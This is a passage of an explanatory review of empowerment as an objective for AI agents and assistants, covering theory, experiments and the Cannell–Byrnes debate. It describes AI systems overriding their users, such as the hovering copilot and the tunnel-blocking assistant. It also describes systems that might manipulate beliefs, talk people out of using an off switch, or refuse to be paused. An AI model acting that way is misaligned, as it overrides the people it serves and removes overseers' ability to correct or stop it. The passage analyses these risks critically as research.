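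Without noise, a continuous channel can have infinite capacity, since an exact position could encode any amount of information. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that small noise lowers every state's empowerment by the same constant, so its size doesn't affect which state ranks highest. That derivation assumes continuous actions. Jung and colleagues use a finite set of actions, and there the amount of noise matters a great deal. Too little makes every action seem to have a distinct result, so nearly all states get the maximum score, while too much makes the results hard to tell apart. They set the noise and the number of steps by trial and error.

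All these methods compute empowerment in the world model, so the model's errors affect their results. A model with little data about a place may predict noisy outcomes there. Salge and colleagues warn that the agent may then avoid the place and never learn how much control it would have there. Jung and colleagues counter this by raising the score of uncertain states towards the highest possible empowerment, which encourages the agent to explore them. Uncertainty penalties do the opposite, keeping a planner away from states where the model may be wrong, so raising the score suits an agent that is still learning more than one that must avoid mistakes.

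### Balancing a pole without a task reward

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on control problems that normally come with a reward. In the first, a pole hangs from a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. The agent knew the physics and looked three steps ahead, comparing 125 action sequences for each state it could move to. It swung the pole up and kept it balanced, almost as directly as a controller designed for the task.

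A pole near the top can fall either way after a small push, so the agent can reach many futures. The bicycle rider stays up for a similar reason, because once the bicycle has fallen, every action has the same result and empowerment is zero.

In the hardest test, the agent controlled a two-part gymnast that hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. The agent swung the gymnast up into a handstand and held it there. One of the agent's three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand. That controller can't perform the swing, so empowerment still guided the agent to where the controller works.

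The agent also learned the physics of the single pole from scratch. It reached its final performance after three episodes, while RMAX, a standard reinforcement learning method that was given the task's cost function, took between 23 and 165. This comparison overstates empowerment's advantage, because its world model could generalise between nearby states, while the version of RMAX tested here had to visit each cell of a grid. RMAX also ended up slightly better at the task.

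*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines empowerment with planners that sample many action sequences. Earlier controllers often measured empowerment around a plan of doing nothing. This method measures it around each candidate plan, so planners such as the cross-entropy method can use it as an ordinary score. Chung and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole, both with empowerment alone and with an added task score that gave a point for each moment the pole was within about 6 degrees of upright. The table shows how much of the time the pole was upright after the initial swing in each case.

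| Planner | Single pole | Pole on a cart | Double pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral control | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

Every planner failed when it used the task score alone, because random plans almost never reach the top and so nearly all score zero. In the combined score, Chung and colleagues multiplied empowerment by only 0.0001. At that weight, it mostly breaks ties between plans with the same task score, which is close to the original motto.

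In another test, a one-legged robot with no task score got up after a fall and settled into a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight. The method needs many simulated trajectories. Its results depend heavily on how far ahead it simulates, and going further doesn't always help.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks all reward staying "alive", which suits empowerment. If the task were to hold the pole at a slant, their agent would still balance it upright. Their results don't settle whether empowerment matches what people want in general.

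### Curiosity, causal entropic forces and POWER

In AI research, a curious agent commonly earns an internal reward for learning something new. This reward depends on what the agent has already experienced and fades once it can predict its surroundings. Empowerment, as Salge and colleagues explain, depends only on what the agent could do from its current state. A robot that knows the whole grid perfectly earns no more curiosity reward, but it still has 3.70 bits of empowerment in the open and 2.58 in the corner.

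Causal entropic forces push a system towards states from which many different futures could follow. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define the force as

$$F(x) = T_c\,\nabla S_c(x,\tau)$$

where S_c is the entropy of all the paths the system might take from state x over a time τ, and T_c, a temperature, sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of its box and made a cart swing up a pole and balance it. It also made one disc use another to knock a third out of a narrow tube. They suggest that an agent could estimate the force by sampling future histories from a learned world model.

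Path entropy doesn't distinguish what the agent controls from what happens by chance. If the random display ran only while the robot stood beside it, the force would pull the robot towards the display, but the display wouldn't change its empowerment. In a deterministic world, each state has only one future, so the force vanishes, whereas the grid robot's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. The two measures led to similar behaviour on the pole partly because Wissner-Gross and Freer applied random noise only to the parts that the force could move. The random futures then resembled those an agent could bring about deliberately, as in Kappen's path integral control.

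POWER measures how well an agent could achieve many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and V*_R is the total reward that the best policy for R collects from state s. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous step's. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it starts, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step.

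Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can either stay put or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. These values depend on the distribution of reward functions, and a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues nevertheless prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

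The two measures can give very different pictures of the corner. A patient robot can walk out of it, and Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the corner's POWER is therefore within 0.04 of that of a cell four steps away with open floor all round. Two-step empowerment ignores anything the robot could do after its second step, so it is more than one bit lower in the corner than in the open cell.

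### Plasticity

An agent's observations also affect its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this influence plasticity and measure it with the same kind of mathematics, in a form that lets the agent and its environment respond to each other. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over the agent, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Alice's moves on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

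They also prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period has an upper limit, which depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations over ten steps, the limit is about 10 bits. An agent at the limit can gain empowerment only by giving up plasticity, but an agent with little of both can increase either without reducing the other.

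Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, which gives the mouse the most to respond to. At the other end, the mouse has the most control because the lever completely controls the light. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's write-up of a talk by Abel, reports a related suggestion from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. Children seem to seek gains in empowerment rather than empowerment itself, since they lose interest in a toy once they have mastered it.

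## Empowerment as a stand-in for true utility

The pole balancers and the grid robot increased their own empowerment. An AI could instead estimate how much control a person will have in each predicted future, and steer towards futures where they have more. Jacob Cannell proposed this as a goal for advanced AI in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Nobody can write down everything people value, but most long-term goals are easier to reach with more options. Cannell argued that an AI could therefore serve people's values without knowing them.

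### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Someone who wants to write operas and someone who wants to cure a disease both benefit from health, money, knowledge and allies. An AI can help them get these things without knowing either person's final goal. Cannell adds that people's values may change a great deal if they live for centuries or become digital minds. Having more options would still be useful to them after such a change, even if a detailed model of their earlier values could serve them badly.

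Cannell distinguishes a selfish AI from an altruistic one, although both plan in the same way. Each predicts trajectories, finds a particular agent in them, estimates that agent's empowerment and acts to increase it. The selfish AI looks for itself, and the altruistic AI looks for other people. Because the designs differ so little, Cannell expects any technical obstacle to the altruistic AI to hinder the selfish one just as much. His reasoning does not account for the extra work of identifying the people to empower, which a selfish AI avoids because it only has to find itself. An altruistic AI that mistakes a company for a person will empower the company.

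He acknowledges that the similarity makes testing harder. An altruistic AI would also begin by gathering power, which it needs to help anyone, so its early behaviour would look much like a selfish AI's. He hopes to tell the two apart by testing them in sealed simulations and examining their internal workings.

Cannell also states his claim mathematically. Suppose a person's utility is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\,V(w_t)$$

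where V(w_t) is how good the world is at time t, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. He claims that when β is close to 1, planning with a measure of the person's power in place of V leads to about the same trajectory. He cites theorems about instrumental convergence, but the one by Turner and colleagues shows only that most goals favour keeping options open in many environments, not that they lead to the same trajectory. The composer and the medical researcher might both spend ten years earning money and then do completely different things with it.

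### What an option is worth

In the most favourable case, the value of options is easy to calculate. Suppose a person can reach N outcomes and picks the best. Each outcome's value to them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and the assistant knows none of the values. The best outcome is worth less than x only if all N are, which has probability xᴺ, so its average value is

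$$\int_0^1 (1-x^N)\,dx = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

On the open floor of the grid, a person can reach 13 cells in two steps, and the best of them is worth 0.93 on average. In the corner they can reach only six, and the best cell is worth 0.86. Moving them out of the corner therefore helps on average, even if the assistant doesn't know their tastes. Each doubling of the options adds one bit of empowerment, but the benefit shrinks. Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from 13 to 26 adds 0.03.

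The table shows what happens to the comparison when one of the assumptions fails.

| Assumption about the person | 13 outcomes (3.70 bits) | 6 outcomes (2.58 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values, always picks the best | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| The 13 outcomes all share one value | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Considers only three outcomes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finds the best of 13 on 70% of tries or the best of six on 90%, and otherwise picks at random | 0.80 | 0.82 |
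| Ten of the 13 outcomes are worthless | 0.75 | 0.86 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the 13 outcomes in every row. In the second row, the 13 might be parking spaces outside the same cinema, while the six are different towns. Worthless options do no harm to someone who chooses well, but the assistant still counts them. When helping a workshop owner, it would value a new way to break the press as much as a new way to make diamonds.

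The formula also assumes that the person takes the best outcome, and doing so may rule out the others. If only one future remains, their empowerment drops from 3.70 bits to zero even though they got what they wanted.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) proves a more general link between empowerment and reward. It uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how the person actually behaves. Under the theorem's conditions, the person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The person may make mistakes, as long as their probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. But the proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states, and that the person can reach every state given enough time.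 Neither assumption fits someone with particular tastes and a limited lifetime. The result is also only a lower bound, so raising effective empowerment doesn't guarantee that reward will rise.

### Power that nobody spends

Several readers of Cannell's post objected that people want power in order to use it. Charlie Steiner wrote that an AI that just wanted him to be powerful would oppose him doing the things he wanted power for, because he might spend his power on them. Suppose a person has 100 coins, which grow by 5% a year if saved, and the assistant measures the person's options by how many coins they will have next year. Every year, saving scores higher than spending, so after 50 years the person has about 1,150 coins and has bought nothing.

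Cannell agreed that empowerment favours saving, which is why the title of his post includes the word "almost". He would have the AI learn a separate model of short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal, and use empowerment only for the long term. He expects the short-term part to be much easier to learn. He also thinks that many apparent cases of spending exchange one kind of power for another. A tourist who pays for a submarine trip has less money but gains knowledge and a story to tell friends. The critic who raised the submarine example replied that the boundary between short and long term is hard to set, because the AI becomes short-sighted if it is too near and the person never gets to spend anything if it is too far away.

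Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, developed the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He argued that an AI that always wants people to have more power later would never want them to trade that power for beauty, friendship or fun. Cannell answered that the designers could set a date. An AI that maximises people's empowerment in 2048 won't care how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the specific problem, but the AI would still oppose people giving up power before 2048 unless its model of short-term pleasures gave them more weight than the lost power.

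Byrnes also doubted that the combination would need empowerment. If designers could add a good enough model of what people want, an AI aiming directly at human flourishing would give people power anyway, as a means to that end.

Another reader, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if she decided to end her life after five hundred good years. Cannell said that it would try to stop her, and that a perfectly aligned AI would do the same. His example was a man whose brain tumour makes him suicidal, and who, before he fell ill, would have wanted to be protected from that. The example is a persuasive argument for treating the illness, but it doesn't address her question about a considered decision by a healthy person. Her wider concern was that she wouldn't really be in control if she had to overpower or bargain with the AI to reduce her own empowerment.

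Cannell replied that an AI seeking to empower people also seeks to give them power over itself. An AI that maximises people's later empowerment could have a reason to install an off switch, since the switch gives them one more option. But it could also have a reason to talk them out of pressing the switch, since doing so would remove everything the AI would have made possible.

### Drives and changed desires

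Cannell argues that empowerment underlies most human values, including curiosity, social status and much of what people find fun. He makes an exception for sex and reproduction. If he is right, an AI that increases people's empowerment will also give them much of what they value.

Byrnes thinks evolution gave people many separate innate drives that together approximate empowerment. Fear of heights keeps people from falls that would end all their options, but someone backing away from a cliff isn't calculating options. People want fun and friendship for their own sake. The approximation can fail under new conditions. Byrnes imagines a system of automated contracts that coordinates people better than trust and friendship do. An AI might then make people more powerful by removing their feelings of friendship, which he would consider a loss.

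Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how drives such as the desire for status arise. Cannell believes that infants learn to influence their parents' beliefs from the same general learning signal that teaches them to control their limbs, and that the desire for status grows out of this. Byrnes believes that the desire for status is innate. Resolving this disagreement wouldn't settle whether empowerment is a good goal for an AI, since a child might learn to value friends for the influence they bring and still, as an adult, want friends who bring none.

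Byrnes also compared two ways an AI could spend a day increasing a person's later empowerment. It could gather resources and hand them over, or it could make the person want power more, so that they gather more resources themselves from then on. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself. He added that the AI has to preserve the person's identity, because otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner thought that a planner would treat identity as a constraint and change anything the constraint didn't protect.

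The definition of empowerment gives some support to both sides. In a given state, ordinary empowerment doesn't depend on what the person wants, because it is a maximum over all possible behaviour. But a person's desires affect which states they move to. Someone who loves travelling spends their savings on it, so an assistant could raise their future empowerment by making them lose interest. Effective empowerment depends on desires directly, so a person who always wants the lamp on has no effective empowerment over it.

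### Mistakes and conflicts

People sometimes use their options badly. One critic pointed to shielded electrical sockets and fences at the top of stairs, which make people safer by taking options away. Cannell replied that these restrictions increase empowerment in the long run, because death and disability remove far more options than a fence does. He argued that the AI should compute a child's empowerment from its own understanding of stairs, even if the child doesn't understand the danger.

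Cannell had said that the AI wouldn't need to model human irrationality, which his critic considered most of the alignment problem. One of Cannell's own examples conflicts with this. Some sequences of keystrokes would give anyone who typed them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple count of what a person could do includes those sequences, so it would rate everyone with a keyboard as rich. Cannell concluded that a realistic measure should count only what the person could actually work out. To use that measure, the AI needs a model of how people reason and where they go wrong.

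The same critic thought it would be terrible if an AI taught people an easy way to build a nuclear weapon in a garage. Each person who learned the method would gain an option that endangered everyone else's options. Cannell suggested empowering humanity broadly, perhaps by treating it as one coordinated agent, but wasn't sure how to combine people's empowerment. Treating people as one agent ignores how power is distributed among them. If Alice can choose among 1,024 outcomes and Bob has no choice, their joint empowerment is 10 bits, the same as if each independently chooses among 32.

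### Early assistants

Researchers had built small assistants of this kind before Cannell's post. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how much the final states varied. The researchers combined this estimate with the task's own reward to train a copilot for a simulated moon landing. The copilot helped the pilot land when empowerment had a moderate weight, but when the weight was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go.

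Cannell attributed the hovering to the game's short horizon, arguing that a pilot with limited fuel and years of life after the mission would have more options after landing safely than while hovering. That may be true, but someone then has to choose a horizon long enough for the particular task, and empowerment was attractive because it worked without knowledge of the task.

The horizon also mattered in a 2021 experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, which Cannell cites as an early test of his idea. Their assistant increased the number of states another agent could reach. It learned to open a door for that agent. When it planned far enough ahead, it also learned to get out of the way so that the agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the agent would have few options inside.

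Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger environments. Their assistant learns to predict future states, once with knowledge of the person's current action and once without. Its reward is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$r = \log\frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_{\text{human}})}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

Here s is the current state and s⁺ is a later one. If s⁺ has a probability of 80% after the person's action and 20% when the action is unknown, the reward for reaching it is log₂(80/20) = 2 bits. The effective empowerment is the average of this reward over actions and outcomes.

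They first tested the method on a grid where the assistant can move obstacles out of a simulated person's way. With two obstacles, it eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method, though it learned more slowly. With more obstacles, it did clearly better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant controlled one cook, and a program that imitated human players controlled the other. The table gives the average rewards.

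| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowering assistant beat the random one by 21% to 40%. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because that method did no better than random assistance in two of the three kitchens. In one episode, the empowering assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead gave the cook's actions more influence, but finishing the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

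Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. They give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child, and say they don't want an assistant to discourage people from having children. They also note that anyone could reverse the sign of the reward to train an assistant to disempower a political opponent.

### A coding assistant that stops early

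Coding assistants often write a long block of code that begins well and then solves the wrong problem. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to train a language model to write the obvious part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

The Empower method starts from a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop. Predictable text carries little information about how the program will develop, so a programmer has little effective empowerment while typing it.

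The unpredictability of the next piece of text is only loosely linked to empowerment, because it sets only an upper limit on how much that text affects the rest of the program. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. Empower therefore leaves people the unpredictable choices, including some unimportant ones.

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions that another language model, Gemma-3-27B, had written for 4,138 programming problems. Gemma also simulated the programmer's role in the simulated tests. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant, Empower's success rate on 554 new problems was more than double that of the best competing method. The training data may partly explain these results, since the assistant had learned to complete text written by the same model it was helping.

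The user study avoids that problem. Eighteen people worked on a programming task with two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model, limited to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by participants | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
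| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants rated Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance.

The lower number of deleted characters is weaker evidence than it looks, because Empower's suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. The study supports the conclusion that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but we can't tell whether empowerment was the reason, because the study didn't include an assistant trained only to make short suggestions.

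### Helping one person at another's expense

Each of these assistants had only one person to help. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They measure the harm as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The policy π is the trained assistant's, and π_ref is that of a reference assistant, for example one that acts at random. A positive D_B means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

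Suppose the assistant moves a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's. If the user goes from 6 reachable cells to 13 and the bystander goes from 13 to 6, the user's empowerment rises by 1.12 bits and the bystander's falls by the same amount. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment scores this as an improvement.

Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses such trade-offs often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the experiments matter more. The researchers generated grid worlds with different numbers of walls and boxes. In some versions the assistant had a body and had to push or pull boxes, and in others it could move any box directly. The user and the bystander each pursued goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached.

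Depending on the conditions, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the environments, counting any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If an assistant's side effects were as likely to help as to harm, about half the environments would show a drop, so the figures near 96% are much stronger evidence of a tendency to harm than those near 27%. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The bystanders followed fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how much empowerment real people could recover by adapting.

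### Sampling by empowerment

When a reader asked Cannell for a formal version of his proposal, he described a sampling planner that draws a trajectory with probability proportional to

$$p_0(h)\,P(h)$$

where P(h) is the discounted empowerment of the people in the trajectory. He said that this style of planning avoids adversarial optimisation because it combines prediction and utility in one objective. The formula multiplies by the score itself, without an exponential, and this makes a large difference when the score is wrong.

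One of Cannell's readers described a case where empowerment is a poor stand-in for utility. A person sits in front of a box that encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every input leads to a different future, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they can't tell which input leads to which future.

Suppose the box has 1,024 keys, so two presses select one of about a million futures, or 20 bits. In the base distribution, the assistant leaves the person in the corner of the grid 90% of the time, helps them into the open almost 10% of the time, and puts them in front of the box one time in a million. With exponential weighting at a temperature of 1 nat, the weight is the number of reachable outcomes. At half that temperature, the weight is the square of that number.

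| Trajectory | Empowerment | Cannell's formula | Exponential, T = 1 nat | Exponential, T = 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the corner | 2.58 bits | 86.3% | 69.7% | 0.003% |
| Moves into the open | 3.70 bits | 13.7% | 16.8% | 0.002% |
| Sits at the box | 20 bits | 0.0007% | 13.5% | 99.995% |

With Cannell's formula, the assistant almost never chooses the box, but its chance of moving the person into the open rises only from 10% to 13.7%. Cannell expected planners to retrain on their own samples, and each round would multiply the probabilities by the score again. It would take seven rounds for the assistant to become more likely to move the person into the open than to leave them in the corner, and by then it would choose the box 44% of the time.

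Empowerment also has no upper limit like the one that protected the face generator. Two more key presses would double the box's score to 40 bits, and at T = 1 the planner would choose the box almost every time.

### Measuring whether people can reach their goals

Heitzig and Potham propose a different measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their AI uses a world model to manage human power and has no other reward. Under soft maximisation, the AI tends to choose actions that increase the measure, but does not always choose the one with the highest estimate.

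*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes how to build such a measure. The world model includes a prediction of how people would act if they had various goals. For each person and each possible goal, the AI estimates how capable the person is of attaining that goal. It combines these estimates into a measure of the person's power, then combines the power of all the people at one moment. Finally, it combines the results over future moments and possible trajectories.

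Counting attainable goals removes the error with the encrypting box, if the predictions about people are right. The simplest version adds up a person's chances of success over all the goals they might have. Someone who can reliably reach any of 13 cells scores 13. At the box, each of the million goals succeeds about once in a million tries, so the score is about 1, the same as for a person with no control. A sampler that weights trajectories by this score would choose the box even less often than the base distribution does.

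How the AI treats bystanders depends on how it combines people's power. Suppose two people can each attain six goals, and the AI can change this to 13 for one and three for the other. The change raises the sum from 12 to 16 and the product from 36 to 39, so an AI that maximises either would make it. An AI that minimises the sum of 1/N, where N is the number of goals each person can attain, would reject it, because that sum rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Someone has to choose among these rules by judging what is fair, because the world model can't supply that judgement.

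Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible. They also say it might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, or refuse to let people pause or destroy it when doing so would raise total human power. They leave open whether these effects are undesirable. A developer might want to be able to stop the AI because its measure of power could be wrong, and a refusal to pause would then be a serious failure.

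They base their cautious optimism on an analysis of simple situations and a grid-world experiment, and they call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which faulty training leaves the AI with a convenient but inaccurate world model, particularly of how people behave. If the model wrongly predicts that people can work out the encrypting box's code, the box's score rises from 1 to about a million, and the planner again chooses it 13.5% of the time.
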